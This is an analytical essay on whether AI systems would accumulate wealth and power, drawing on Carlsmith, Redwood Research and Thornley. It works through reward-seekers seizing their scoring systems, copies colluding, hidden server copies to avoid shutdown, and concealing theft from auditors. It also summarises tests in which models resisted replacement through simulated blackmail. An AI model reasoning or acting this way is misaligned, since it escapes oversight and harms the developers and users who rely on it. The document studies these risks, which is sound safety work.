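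*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an AI that wants the maximum reward at every moment forever. It would need a steady supply of electricity and spare parts for its computer, which might lead it to control much of the economy. It might also behave well for a long time to avoid suspicion until it could succeed. But because this AI's goal never ends, the patience view already predicts that it would accumulate wealth.

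Carlsmith identifies an intermediate case that provides the best argument that an apparently short goal could lead to slow accumulation. Developers sometimes change a score after the event, and an AI trained this way might come to want a high number in the database that nobody ever edits. Even if it earned the number for an hour's work, it would have to protect it indefinitely. If guarding and running the database cost $100,000 a year, the AI would need a fund of $2 million, earning 5 per cent, to pay for it indefinitely. Carlsmith regards such a system as closely related to a reward-seeker but not a true one, because its horizon extends beyond the episode.

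Reward-seekers are one kind of what Redwood Research calls fitness-seekers, AIs that aim to do well in whatever process selects their behaviour, such as training or a developer's choice of which model to use. Another kind cares only about the reward that follows its current action, so it may be even more short-sighted than a reward-seeker. A third, the deployment influence-seeker, wants developers to choose it to do the work, and will give up a high score if that helps. Its horizon is usually as long as it stays in use, which could be months. It might want money to pay for flattering reviews of its work, and it would have a reason to hide the payments, since developers who found out would probably replace it. These examples don't show how often training would produce such systems.

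Redwood Research's 2026 essay *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that a fitness-seeker might take over even though it wants very little. It calls this outcome enforcement. An AI that wants full marks for its work may eventually find taking control more reliable than doing the work and depending on unpredictable people to give it the marks. If the AI thinks that developers will give it full marks 95 per cent of the time, and that a takeover has a 60 per cent chance of success, it will do the work. If the chance of success rises to 99 per cent, it will take over, even though the developers could easily have given it full marks.

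This comparison leaves out anything else the AI might care about, such as scruples like those that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank. Redwood Research also somewhat doubts that wanting a reward for one episode would lead an AI directly to take over the world. It finds the argument more convincing for an AI with a longer-term notion of doing well, because such an AI could hardly trust people to keep respecting its interests after they had built much more powerful systems.

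A weaker AI might instead start an unmonitored copy of itself on the developer's computers. The copy would then have a reason to hide what had happened and time to think about how.

Outcome enforcement, in which an AI takes control when it is strong enough, is mostly a form of quick acquisition. A system whose episode ends tonight has no reason to spend years becoming stronger, so if it is strong enough to take control, that is because developers kept building more capable systems and giving them more to do.

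### Many short-lived copies

If a company ran a thousand copies of an AI each day, each for an hour, and every copy put $2 into a shared account, the account would hold $730,000 after a year. Together the copies would have slowly accumulated money, even though none of them lasted long enough to see the account grow.

Copies that all pursued the same distant outcome might do this without a bargain. Fitness-seekers have separate aims, because each copy seeks a high score for its own work. Redwood Research defines an action's "terminal allies" as the actions that work unconditionally towards the same thing. For a reward-seeker, these are the actions that share its reward. A copy working on a different episode is therefore not an ally, and one copy would report another if that raised its own score.

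The copies could try to agree that those that end up in control will reward those that helped. Redwood Research compares the difficulty to the philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker puzzle. A driver offers someone stranded in the desert a lift in return for payment in town. Once in town, the passenger has nothing to gain by paying. A driver who foresees this leaves the passenger in the desert, so both lose out. Similarly, copies that had already seized the scoring system would have no selfish reason to reward their helpers. In theory, reinforcement learning favours agents that don't pay in such situations.

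Copies would also be tempted to let others take the risks. Suppose a hundred copies each expect a score of 0.3. Each copy that joins a plot to seize the scoring system raises the plot's chance of success by half a percentage point, but runs a 2 per cent risk of being caught and given a score of zero. If the plot succeeds, every copy that wasn't caught gets a score of 1, whether or not it helped. If all hundred join, each can expect a score of about 0.64, but a copy that stays out while the other 99 join can expect about 0.65. Every copy does better by staying out, whatever the others do, so no plot takes place and each copy still expects only 0.3.

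Redwood Research does not find these obstacles very reassuring. Once some copies control the scoring, they could reward the rest with almost no effort, so they might do it out of even slight regard for the others or a habit of honoring easy promises. They could also reward each copy according to how much it had helped, though they might judge this badly. A single more ambitious copy could promise the others high scores in return for help, and long-term goals might also spread from one copy to another. If developers trained each copy on its contribution to the whole project's success, the copies could stop having separate aims and might see all their work as one long episode.

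These replies explain a sudden seizure of control better than they explain years of saving. A copy that helps seize the scoring system might get its reward the same afternoon, but a copy that saves $2 for a plot in 2035 would have to care about a score it might get nine years after finishing its work. A copy that cared about that score wouldn't really be a short-horizon system, and one that didn't would spend the $2 on its own task or not bother to save it. Pooling therefore makes quick acquisition by many copies more dangerous, but it does little to explain slow accumulation unless the copies already have a reason to look years ahead.

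### Why a small sum may be enough

The main reply to these arguments is that a system with a modest, short-term goal soon has little use for more money. Carlsmith contrasts an AI that must make as many paperclips as possible across all of time and space with one that must make three to five paperclips before five o'clock today. The second can achieve more than 99 per cent of its goal without doing anything destructive. The agent in the electricity example needs $800, and another $1 million would hardly improve its forecast.

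A short horizon also makes it sensible to aim lower. *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life* (2025) models an agent that tries one strategy after another until one pays more than a chosen target, and then sticks with it. The best target is finite if time is limited, and it rises with the time available. If payoffs follow a bell curve, the agent needs two tries on average to find a strategy that beats the mean, and 44 to find one that is two standard deviations above it. An AI with time for only ten tries will therefore probably settle for a modest way of making money, even if a far more lucrative one exists.

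This reply depends on the AI's score having a ceiling. Giving full marks on a coding exercise takes few resources, and an AI that has them can't score any higher. The shop's AI is scored on its bank balance, so another dollar always raises its score until its year is up. The reply therefore hardly applies to long assigned tasks with an open-ended measure of success.

The other part of the reply is that people are likely to notice misbehaviour by short-horizon systems early, because these systems can't wait for a safe opportunity. An AI that is saving for 2040 can pass up many chances to steal and take only the safest, whereas an agent with ten minutes left to finish its job must misuse a payment card now or not at all, and has no reason to hide the charge from whoever reads next month's statement. Redwood Research expects developers to see strong evidence of misaligned motives in many fitness-seekers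 before the systems become dangerous.

Developers might also expose such motives through what Carlsmith and others call an honest test. They could truthfully tell an AI that it will get the highest score on this episode if it moves $100 out of a customer's account. A reward-seeker that believed them would move the money, even if it knew the developers would then stop using the AI. A schemer might leave the money alone, because keeping the developers' trust could be far more useful to it later.

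Visibility helps less when episodes are long. Carlsmith notes that a system whose goal ends with the episode may still hide its motives if people would otherwise shut it down partway through. If the episode ends in December, an AI that steals from the shop in March has to keep the theft secret until then. Influence-seekers also have good reason to hide.

Developers' response to the evidence may also make things worse. Cotra expects them to give low scores to the misbehaviour they catch and then carry on. That discourages misbehaviour that people might discover and punish, but a successful takeover would still earn a high score, so training favours more patient strategies. An AI that loses points every time it uses a stolen card might learn not to steal, or it might learn to steal only from accounts that nobody checks. Redwood Research adds that early misbehaviour may never look serious enough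 to make developers stop.

### Satisfying cheap preferences on purpose

If an AI wants something that costs almost nothing, developers could give it to the AI. Redwood Research suggests doing this for as long as the AI appears to cooperate. In the electricity example, the town could give the agent an $800 budget, which would remove its reason for using the card. Developers would give a reward-seeker the score itself.

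For example, an AI expects an average score of 0.5 for its work and would get zero if it tried to seize the scoring system and failed. The attempt is worthwhile if it has more than a 50 per cent chance of success. Its developers now promise a score of 0.9 for any work, unless they catch the AI undermining them, and up to 0.1 more for doing the work well. If the AI is 98 per cent sure that they will keep their word, cooperating is worth at least 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.88, so an attempt now needs more than an 88 per cent chance of success. The AI may also work more honestly, since making poor work look good can add at most 0.1 to its score.

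This could go wrong in several ways. The AI has to believe the promise, and it may not if it has seen developers deceive AIs in tests. It may also put in less effort, because only a tenth of its score now depends on the quality of its work. And the promise doesn't help against an AI that is almost certain it can take control. Redwood Research sees the proposal as a way to keep AIs cooperating for longer, not as a permanent solution.

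Satisfying an AI's easily satisfied preferences can also make its harder ones more important. Suppose an AI wants a high score nine times as much as it wants a fortune in twenty years. While the score is uncertain, the AI concentrates on that. Once the score is guaranteed, the fortune is the main thing left to work for, although the risk of losing the score would still make the AI cautious. Redwood Research describes a similar change in influence-seekers. A system that is already in use and can't gain much more influence in the near future may start to give more weight to keeping its influence for longer. Satisfying a short-term goal could therefore lengthen the AI's horizon.

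Finally, people other than developers, and other AIs, can also offer rewards that are easy to provide. A swindler, or an AI with a goal decades away, could promise a reward-seeker a high score for moving money into a particular account. If the reward-seeker believed the promise, it could move the money without caring what it was for. A patient person or AI could build up a fortune this way through thousands of reward-seekers, each seeking only a good score for an hour's work.

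## The case that the risk of removal decides

The Esperantist AI cares about the world in twenty years, so the growth calculation favours investing its $10,000. But suppose its developer will replace it next spring and close its accounts. Then it could not spend the money on lessons later, however patient it is, and it would do better to hire a teacher this week. On this view, whether an AI saves depends mainly on how long it can expect to keep running and keep its money.

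### Turning a chance of survival into a discount rate

Hutter's discount factor stands for a chance of survival, so it applies even to an AI that doesn't mind when a reward arrives. Suppose such an AI has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each month. A reward ten months away is worth nothing to it unless it survives that long, so on average it gives the reward the same weight as an impatient AI that was sure to survive but had a discount factor of 0.95 per month. The two AIs would therefore make the same choices.

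If an AI discounts the future at a rate of d per year and faces a removal risk of h per year, it gives an outcome T years away a weight of e^(−dT) × e^(−hT), which is e^(−(d + h)T). Its effective discount rate is therefore d + h, and money must grow faster than that to be worth holding.

If the removal risk is constant at h per year, the average service life is 1/h years. An AI that lasts six months on average therefore faces a removal risk of 200 per cent a year, or about 17 per cent a month. The annual figure can exceed 100 per cent because it is a rate, and the probability of removal within a year is 86 per cent.

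Suppose this AI has a discount rate of zero and can invest $10,000 at 30 per cent. In two years the money would grow to about $18,200, but the AI's chance of still being in service then is e^(−4), or about 2 per cent. Investing is therefore worth about $330 on average, compared with $10,000 for spending the money today. Waiting for a 30 per cent return would be worthwhile only if the AI's average service life were longer than three years and four months.

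### How long models stay in service

Six months is only an assumption, but developers publish retirement dates that can be used to check it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Opus 4.1 as retired on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after the date in its name. Counting the same way, Claude Sonnet 4 lasted 13 months and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14. Some older models lasted longer, such as Claude Haiku 3, which ran for 25 months. OpenAI set 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-5 and o3, after about 16 and 20 months, in its API, the service that lets other companies' software use its models. But OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, only about six months after its release.

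| Average service life | Removal risk per year | Chance of lasting two years | Average value of $10,000 held for two years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 200% | 2% | $330 |
| 13 months | 92% | 16% | $2,900 |
| 25 months | 48% | 38% | $7,000 |
| 10 years | 10% | 82% | $14,900 |

Given how long recent models have stayed in service, even a perfectly patient AI would do better to spend at once. But these figures assume that removal is equally likely on any day, whereas developers schedule retirements in advance. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and states that Claude Opus 5.5, launched in September 2026, will not retire before 22 September 2027. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for most of its main models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster retirement, though preview models may get only two weeks.

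A known removal date changes the best plan. An AI that is certain to run for exactly 13 months can invest its $10,000 at 30 per cent, wait until the last week and spend about $13,800. Even without a fixed date, an AI that will get 60 days' warning can stay invested until the warning comes, as long as somebody tells it and it can still make payments. It then loses very little to ordinary retirement. It should hurry because of the risk of removal without notice, for example if an auditor finds the hidden account. Only AIs that misbehave face that risk, and the retirement lists give no evidence of its size.

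An AI may also not know its removal risk, and waiting can then be worthwhile even if the average risk seems to call for spending at once. Suppose it thinks the risk is equally likely to be 200 per cent a year or 10 per cent, an average of 105 per cent. Its chance of lasting ten years is about 18 per cent, nearly all of it from the case in which the risk is low. Its money would have multiplied by 20 by then, so holding $10,000 for ten years is worth about $37,000 on average to a perfectly patient AI. After surviving one year, it should be 87 per cent confident that its risk is the low one, which strengthens the case for waiting.

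Hutter describes a type of discounting that has a similar effect, in which an agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age. He remarks that people rarely plan ahead for more than about as many years as they have lived. An AI that had been in service for five years could reasonably plan further ahead than one that started last week, even if both had the same goal.

Retirement does not have to be final either. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for the long term. It also kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying subscribers after formally retiring it, though it has not committed to doing this for every model. An AI might therefore hope to run again in ten years. Its developer would have to agree, and the revived copy would need to find out about the money and get access to it.

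### When the payoff would come

An AI that saves in order to gain power also needs an opportunity to use its savings. Carlsmith raises this issue by asking when schemers, AIs that behave well in training so that they can gain power later, are supposed to get what they want. An AI that wanted only to satisfy its curiosity might be content if its curiosity survived into later training, which would take no money. One that hoped to escape its developer's control and run somewhere else for a while might need enough to pay for servers. An AI satisfied only by a takeover might need far more money and have to wait much longer.

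To show how removal interferes, Carlsmith imagines a developer that trains a new model each year. The developer can contain the first two, but the third will be able to escape. The first model may keep its goal through training by behaving well, but this doesn't give the third model the same goal. To pass its goal on, the first would have to influence the second's training without anyone noticing, and the second would have to do the same to the third's. Likewise, if the first model saves $50,000 for an escape, the money serves that goal only if the third model finds it and has the same goal.

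Retraining can make the plan fail even when the same model remains in service. Carlsmith compares this to an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years, after which a trillionaire will give him billions of dollars to spend as he likes. Throughout, a machine adjusts his brain to make him better at stacking bricks. By the end he may care about little else and spend the billions on bricks. An AI that expects developers to change its goal in this way has a reason to spend its money before they do. A small change would matter less, because the altered AI might still spend most of the money on something the original would like.

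Carlsmith also asks whether an escape or takeover would succeed, and how much power the AI's own values would end up with. An AI from a second-rank developer might expect an uprising within a few years, but also expect so many other AIs to compete for control that its share would be tiny. Doubt about success and a small share of power both lower the value of a distant payoff, as does the chance of removal. The AI must also care about outcomes as far in the future as the payoff, as the patience view holds.

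Carlsmith adds that rapid progress in AI could shorten the wait for an opportunity. It would probably also shorten the time before a better model replaces this one, so faster progress does not clearly make saving more or less attractive. Whether saving is attractive depends on how long the wait is relative to the model's service life.

### Letting the money outlast the model

Removal risk discourages saving only if nobody will carry out the plan after the AI is removed. An AI that wants a country to ban fishing could give its money to a marine charity that expects to exist for a century. The relevant risk is then that the charity fails or changes its mind. If that risk is 3 per cent a year, a perfectly patient AI would want the charity to invest the money even at an ordinary return of 5 per cent. This solution works for goals about the state of the world, but not for an AI that wants to keep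 running or that, like Hutter's agent, values rewards only if it receives them itself.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes a legal version. Developers would pay misaligned AIs to help prevent takeovers by later, more dangerous ones, for example by revealing their own misalignment or reporting security holes. Because AIs can't enforce contracts in court, the payment would go to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The foundation would invest most of it until people could check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The essay acknowledges that this delay suits only AIs without a high discount rate. An AI could try an illegal equivalent by passing money to a human accomplice, but it couldn't stop the accomplice from keeping it.

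A successor with the same goal could also inherit the money. Suppose developers replace an AI at a rate of h per year, and each new model has a probability s of both sharing its predecessor's goal and gaining control of the savings. The plan to save then fails at a rate of h × (1 − s) per year. With a 13-month service life, h is 92 per cent, so a 30 per cent annual return is worth waiting for only if s is at least about two-thirds. At a 10 per cent return, s must be nearly 90 per cent.

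Redwood Research doubts that early misaligned AIs could count on this. If an AI's goal is mainly about itself, its successor won't share it. If training could produce any of a wide range of goals, two models are unlikely to end up with the same one, and developers could make a match less likely by changing the training data between generations. An AI might try to give its successor the right goal, but it would have to do so secretly, when its developers had failed at the same task without needing to hide it, and it may not yet have worked out its own goals. It can't easily bargain with its successor, because the successor doesn't exist when the AI has to act. These are strong reasons for doubt about any particular long-term goal, but they apply less to a goal that a developer's usual training methods tend to produce in every generation, since each model could then expect the next to pursue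 the same goal without any arrangement between them.

### Paying to stay switched on

Removal risk and impatience have the same effect in the formula, but in practice an AI may be able to spend money on reducing its removal risk. Suppose an AI has $10,000, its service life averages 13 months, and it can pay $5,000 for something, such as a hidden copy on a rented server, that cuts its removal risk to 10 per cent a year. If it is perfectly patient and earns 30 per cent a year, holding the other $5,000 for ten years is worth about $37,000 on average, so it should pay. An AI with a discount rate of 50 per cent should instead spend all $10,000 at once, because its effective discount rate would still be 60 per cent after the purchase, well above its 30 per cent return.

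The philosopher Elliott Thornley generalizes this connection in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), which considers how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His third theorem is that agents patient enough to be useful will make sacrifices early on to influence whether someone presses the button later, and that more patient agents will make greater sacrifices.

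For example, an AI will achieve something worth 100 points in a year if it is still running, and nothing if it isn't. There is a 50 per cent chance that someone will have shut it down by then, and the AI can reduce this to 10 per cent. The reduction adds 40 points on average. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, the AI would give up to 38 points today to reduce the risk. With a factor of 0.5 it would give up to 20, and with a factor of 0 it would give nothing.

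Thornley's theorems depend on conditions that sound innocuous. Given any two outcomes, the agent must either prefer one or value both equally, and its preferences must not be circular. Its preference between two options must not change because a third becomes available. If it values two prizes equally, swapping one for the other in a lottery must not make the lottery better or worse. It must also sometimes accept a worse result now to get a better one later.

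Making an AI value shutdown exactly as much as carrying on would not solve the problem, because carrying on can go well or badly. If the AI values shutdown as much as running with $10,000, it has a reason to stop people pressing the button when it expects to run with $20,000, and a reason to get them to press it when it expects to run with $5,000. An AI whose money is useful only while it runs therefore has more reason to resist shutdown as its savings grow. Thornley uses the theorems to guide the search for a solution, looking for a condition of the theorems that a useful agent could violate. He thinks it might help if the agent could not compare every pair of outcomes. An agent with no preference between running and shutdown, however much money it had, would not spend money to bring about either.

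Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that such theorems need substantial further assumptions and evidence before they support fears of an existential catastrophe. He also argues that worry about the problem has led to technical solutions that substantially reduce AI performance. The first point seems right here, since an AI that would give up 38 points to protect itself from shutdown may have no way to do so. Trying might also increase its risk of removal, for example if developers find the hidden copy on the rented server.

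In some tests, AIs have acted against their own replacement. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a study of AI agents covering up crimes, summarises tests that Anthropic released in June 2025. In some of them, a model with access to a fictional company's emails could discover that another agent with different goals was going to replace it. In many cases the model acted to defend its original goal, sometimes by simulated blackmail. The scenario was fictional and made the conflict between the model and the company easy to see, so the tests do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use. The models used what they already had, and nothing in the summary suggests that they saved up for a later attempt. This is the behaviour the removal view would predict from an AI that is about to be replaced.

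### Growing old with property

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues that the prospect of replacement could make AIs respect property instead of rushing to seize it. His argument assumes that AIs can own property and sell their labour. A misaligned AI that wanted paperclips could then take a job and buy them with its wages. Seizing power would be riskier, since it might fail and bring punishment. Every AI would also expect to become obsolete as better ones appeared. If AIs made a practice of taking wealth from those too weak to defend it, each would eventually become a victim, so they would have a reason to leave people's property alone.

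In this argument, an obsolete AI is like a retired person, who stops earning but keeps a pension. An AI that expected this would accumulate wealth slowly and lawfully, because it would keep its money after it stopped being useful. Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights*, a newer version of the argument, treats secure property as a convention that people keep because everyone expects everyone else to. The convention doesn't depend on affection, shared values or a balance of power. Even if people no longer did any useful work, taking their property would weaken the convention that protects the AIs' own. In a 2026 AXRP interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he adds that if AIs could demand wages, companies would have more commercial incentive to align them.

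Whether an AI gains from joining a seizure of people's property depends on how patient it is. Suppose an AI receives $50,000 a year from its investments and faces a 1 per cent yearly risk of losing them. Joining other AIs in the seizure would bring it $200,000 now, but would raise that risk to 5 per cent by weakening property rights. With a discount rate of 2 per cent, the income is worth $50,000 ÷ 0.03, or about $1.67 million, before the seizure and about $710,000 after it, so the AI should refuse. With a discount rate of 50 per cent, the income's value falls only from about $98,000 to $91,000, so the AI should join in. If Barnett is right, a long horizon makes an AI more likely to save but also gives it a reason to preserve the laws that protect its savings.

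The main reply is that AIs could take property from people and continue to respect it among themselves. A rule that only AIs may own things would keep an AI's savings safe in its old age, because it will never become human. Societies have denied property rights to some groups before while protecting other owners. Slavery denied property to enslaved people, and the old English doctrine of coverture put a married woman's property largely under her husband's control. Much more capable AIs might also find it easier than people do to agree on a new rule and enforce it.

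Defenders of the argument can answer that once AIs have agreed to exclude humans, the newest AIs could agree to exclude those more than two years old, and an AI that foresaw this might not want to start. But this works only if the line between humans and AIs looks as arbitrary to AIs as a line between two generations of AIs, and it may not. The reply that AIs could exclude only humans therefore seems stronger if AIs are much more capable than people and resemble one another. Barnett's case is better if there are many different AIs and most disputes have both people and AIs on each side.

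The argument also doesn't describe AIs' present situation, since they can't own the money they earn. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a later essay arguing for legal rights, Barnett expects unaligned AIs to seek autonomy either by escaping or by persuading people to let them own property and make contracts. In the formula, such rights would lower the risk of losing money and so make saving more attractive to patient AIs, including misaligned ones.

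The risk of a disaster can also lead AI agents to act in ways that make it more likely. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divide their computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing evaluations without solving the intended problem. The agents value both their firm's profit and their score on the unauthorised task. Diverting more capacity to that task raises the chance of a disaster that destroys part of the whole economy's output. A 20 per cent chance of losing half of all output lowers the expected return on useful work by 10 per cent but does not affect the score, so the agents divert more capacity, which raises the chance of disaster further.

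The same economy can therefore settle into a state with little diversion or a lot, depending on what the agents expect. Pinter's main model contains no saving, but the reasoning carries over to an AI deciding whether to build up lawful wealth or take what it can now, because the more it expects a collapse, the less its savings are worth. To estimate the likely size of the effect, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values. Their central estimates led to a single outcome with relatively little diversion, and the shared risk added hardly anything to it. But their adverse scenarios led to much larger losses.

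## Whether training gives an AI goals that outlast its task

A long service life gives an AI a reason to save only if it has a goal about the years ahead, and training does not obviously produce one. Developers can score an AI only on what has happened by the time they score it, so a training run that ends this December can't reward an AI for the state of the world in 2046. The AI might still end up with a goal about 2046, just as some people care about what will happen in a trillion years although evolution has been at work for only a few billion.

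### Two meanings of "episode"

Carlsmith defines the "incentivized episode" as the span of time over which training penalises an AI for ignoring the results of its actions. He distinguishes it from the "intuitive episode", the unit that looks natural to developers, such as a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode depends on how the training method works, whatever developers choose to call an episode, and they may misjudge it.

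If training starts on 1 January and ends on 1 July, the incentivized episode is at most six months long, because no adjustment to the AI could depend on anything later. It may be much shorter. If developers count an AI's gold coins after ten minutes and adjust the AI according to the total, the incentivized episode is ten minutes. An AI that aims to have as many coins as possible after ten minutes may score exactly as well as one that aims to have as many as possible forever. Training therefore doesn't push the AI towards the longer-term goal, but it doesn't rule it out.

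Training doesn't necessarily favour the behaviour that earns the most reward over the whole run. In an example of Carlsmith's, an agent can each day either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent, and the developers treat each day as an episode. An agent that always gives would average 10 points a day, and one that always takes would average 1. Yet basic policy-gradient training, which makes an action more likely if a high reward follows it within the episode, teaches the agent to take, because taking adds a point to today's reward, while yesterday's gift arrives whatever the agent does today.

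The incentivized episode can also be longer than it looks. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but the usual design lets the accuracy of later predictions affect how the model processes earlier text. Training therefore rewards the model for doing some work in advance, so treating each token as a separate episode would understate how far ahead the model has reason to look.

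Selecting among trained agents can have the same effect. Carlsmith imagines developers who train 1,000 agents to play the computer game StarCraft, let each play 100 games, and keep the one that does best in the last game. An agent that could sacrifice points in earlier games to do better in the hundredth would have an advantage, even if training adjusted each agent after every game based only on that game. He thinks this selection may be much weaker than the adjustments.

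### Experiments on incentives that cross episodes

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a game that an agent plays against its own past self. In each round, the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did in the round before:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
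| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

In each round of the test, an agent earns half a point more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever it did last time, but it then loses a whole point in the next round. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so the learning method was supposed to consider only the current round. An agent passed if it learned to defect, because learning to cooperate meant it had responded to an incentive that the researchers meant to hide from it.

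Agents with ordinary training almost always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many learners train side by side and, at regular intervals, copies of the best 20 per cent replace the worst 20 per cent. With large populations, the agents often failed. A learner that has been cooperating enters the last round of an interval in a good position that it created for itself, so it scores better than a learner that has been defecting and is more likely to be copied. Cooperation spread most when the intervals were short and the populations large.

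Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action and usually picks the one with the higher estimate, sometimes failed without any selection between learners. If the agent's previous action were equally likely to be cooperating or defecting, its average reward would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But the agent tends to repeat its actions, so it usually defects after defecting, which earns −0.5, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. Its estimates for the two actions can therefore end up about equal. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. In another set of five, which Carlsmith reprints, two agents learned to cooperate almost 90 per cent of the time.

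The experiment showed that a developer can set the discount factor to 0 and still get behaviour that gives up reward now for more later, even though the agents in the main version of the game had a single adjustable number and weren't planning for the future. The same might happen with money. The shop's AI with a nightly score had no reason to buy the packing machine. But if the owner ran twenty such AIs and, after a year, copied the one with the richest shop, any AI that happened to buy the machine would be more likely to be copied.

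Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy: rotating the learners through separate copies of the game so that one learner's sacrifice benefited another. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached as much as 20 per cent with ten learners and the shortest interval. The remedy did not work well in a more realistic simulation of a service that recommends news articles. In that simulation, selection between learners made the predictions more accurate but also changed the users' interests faster and further.

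### Two routes to a far-reaching goal

Even if training applies no pressure beyond the episode, an AI may develop a goal that extends beyond it. Carlsmith describes two ways this could happen. In one, the goal arises because it leads the AI to play along with training, and in the other it arises for different reasons.

An AI may acquire a goal that outlasts its task incidentally. While it is learning to collect gold coins, it may not know that other episodes exist, so "get gold coins" works perfectly well as a goal without a time limit. Later it learns how training works and realises that it could collect far more coins if its goal survived training unchanged, so it starts behaving well in order to be free to collect them afterwards. The goal might also develop after the AI understands training, as when a research AI gradually comes to want to understand as much about the universe as it can.

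The main reason to expect training to give an AI goals that outlast its task is that goals don't usually have a time limit. If developers give an AI five minutes to solve a maths problem, it may learn to want the problem solved, and that goal doesn't expire after five minutes. An AI may not even measure time in minutes. Its budget during training might be 100 clicks or a certain number of tokens, and 100 clicks could take two days if a user doesn't reply until the next morning. Carlsmith thinks this makes goals that extend past the episode somewhat more likely, because a goal limited to the episode would have to end at a particular moment of calendar time.

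An AI could also acquire such a goal by thinking about what it wants. Training might leave it with a mix of habits and impulses that favour gold coins, and when it tries to make sense of them, it might conclude that it wants as many coins as possible over all time. Some people have come to care about the very distant future by reflecting on ethics. Carlsmith gives this comparison little weight, since plenty of people never reflect like this, and many who do still focus on the near future.

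Training penalises a long-term goal whenever it interferes with the current task. An AI given five minutes to work on a maths problem gets no marks if it spends them writing an appeal for mathematicians to solve it within the next century. Developers can create such conflicts deliberately, by offering the AI a chance to give up coins now for more coins later and adjusting it whenever it accepts. Carlsmith considers this a real reason for optimism as long as the AI doesn't yet understand that it is in training. Once it does, it may refuse the offer to avoid revealing its goal.

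Steven Byrnes, who writes about the risks of brain-like AI, is more pessimistic about punishing bad behaviour. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, he compares an AI to a prisoner whom the guards catch and punish after several escape attempts. The prisoner still wants to leave, and does so when a riot leaves the gates open. Byrnes thinks an AI that developers catch in a trap will likewise learn to recognise traps. The comparison works well for an AI that already has a firm goal and enough understanding to look for a safer opportunity, but less well early on, when training is still forming whatever goals the AI will have.

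The other route begins with an AI that already understands training but has a short-term goal that doesn't earn the highest score, such as satisfying its curiosity within the episode. Training could raise its score either by making it care about the task or by extending its curiosity into the distant future. In the second case, the AI would do the task well in order to be free to explore later.

However, training changes an AI in small steps, and each step has to improve the score. An AI whose curiosity extends slightly further ahead may gain nothing by behaving well, especially if developers could still retrain it within that time. Carlsmith compares this to turning someone who mostly wants to spend the evening with his family into someone devoted to the far future, through tiny changes to his brain that must each be an improvement. He warns that this may only seem impossible, just as the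 evolution of eyes in small steps has seemed impossible to people. A less demanding possibility is that a long-term goal appears by chance in one small part of the AI's thinking, and training then strengthens that part because it helps with the score.

The two routes would probably lead to different goals. If long-term goals arise by accident, many of them will require little money, such as keeping one garden alive for fifty years. If training extends an AI's goals because longer-term goals make it play along with training, it will favour goals that give the AI a strong reason to wait, and wanting resources gives one of the strongest. But the AI need not want the resources for itself. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an AI wants its developers to get pay rises and earns high scores because that helps them.

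### Longer tasks

METR's measurements of task horizon, which now reach the 16-hour limit of its tests, record only whether an AI completes a task. They don't show how far ahead its goals extend, because they don't test what it would give up for a payoff after the task ends. Training an AI on tasks that take a person 16 hours also wouldn't necessarily give it 16-hour episodes. If the AI worked eight times as fast as a person, it would finish in two hours, and if it were scored immediately, training would not penalise it for ignoring what happened afterwards.

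Training on longer episodes could still make distant goals more likely. Carlsmith imagines an AI trained on episodes lasting a calendar month. For practical purposes, a month is no closer to a trillion years than five minutes is. With episodes of either length, training puts no direct pressure on the AI to care about what happens afterwards, and it penalises the AI for neglecting the task. But an AI that has to plan for a month learns to trace the later consequences of its actions and predict them accurately. If an AI needs habits like these before it can pursue a distant goal, long episodes would already have taught it much of what it needs. Carlsmith also suspects that an AI used to planning over a month would be quicker to ignore the deadline and plan for the indefinite future, though he says he can't justify this.

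The reasoning about habits is plausible, but people often learn to plan well for a period without caring about anything beyond it. A campaign manager may spend two years working towards an election and have no interest in how the candidate governs. Long episodes also change the AI's behaviour without extending its goal past the episode, because a reward-seeker with a month has time for schemes that would not fit into five minutes. Someone who saw only the schemes could easily mistake the reward-seeker for an AI whose goal extends past the episode.

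Training episodes can't always be as long as the tasks people want done. An owner who wanted an AI to maximise a company's yearly profit could score it after each year, but would get only ten rounds of feedback in a decade. The owner might instead score the AI each day on whether its decisions seem likely to raise profits over the next year. Carlsmith treats daily scoring of this kind as a deliberate attempt to give the AI a beyond-episode goal. If it works, the AI cares about next year's profits, although its scores never depended on what those profits turned out to be.

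The attempt to give the AI a long-term goal might also fail, leaving an AI that cares only about the daily assessment. Or it might produce a long-term goal that is slightly wrong. An owner may be able to tell that a decision will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will also poison a river. An AI that cares about the river would then get the same scores as one that doesn't. If the owner judged perfectly, no strategy would score higher than pursuing profit as intended, so the AI would gain nothing by faking. The worse the owner's foresight, the more kinds of long-term goal would pass the assessment.

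Developers' attempts to make AI safe also push it toward goals that outlast its task. Carlsmith points out that a developer who trains a chatbot to be harmless wants it to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. The training covers one conversation, but the developer wants the chatbot to care about harm that happens long afterward.

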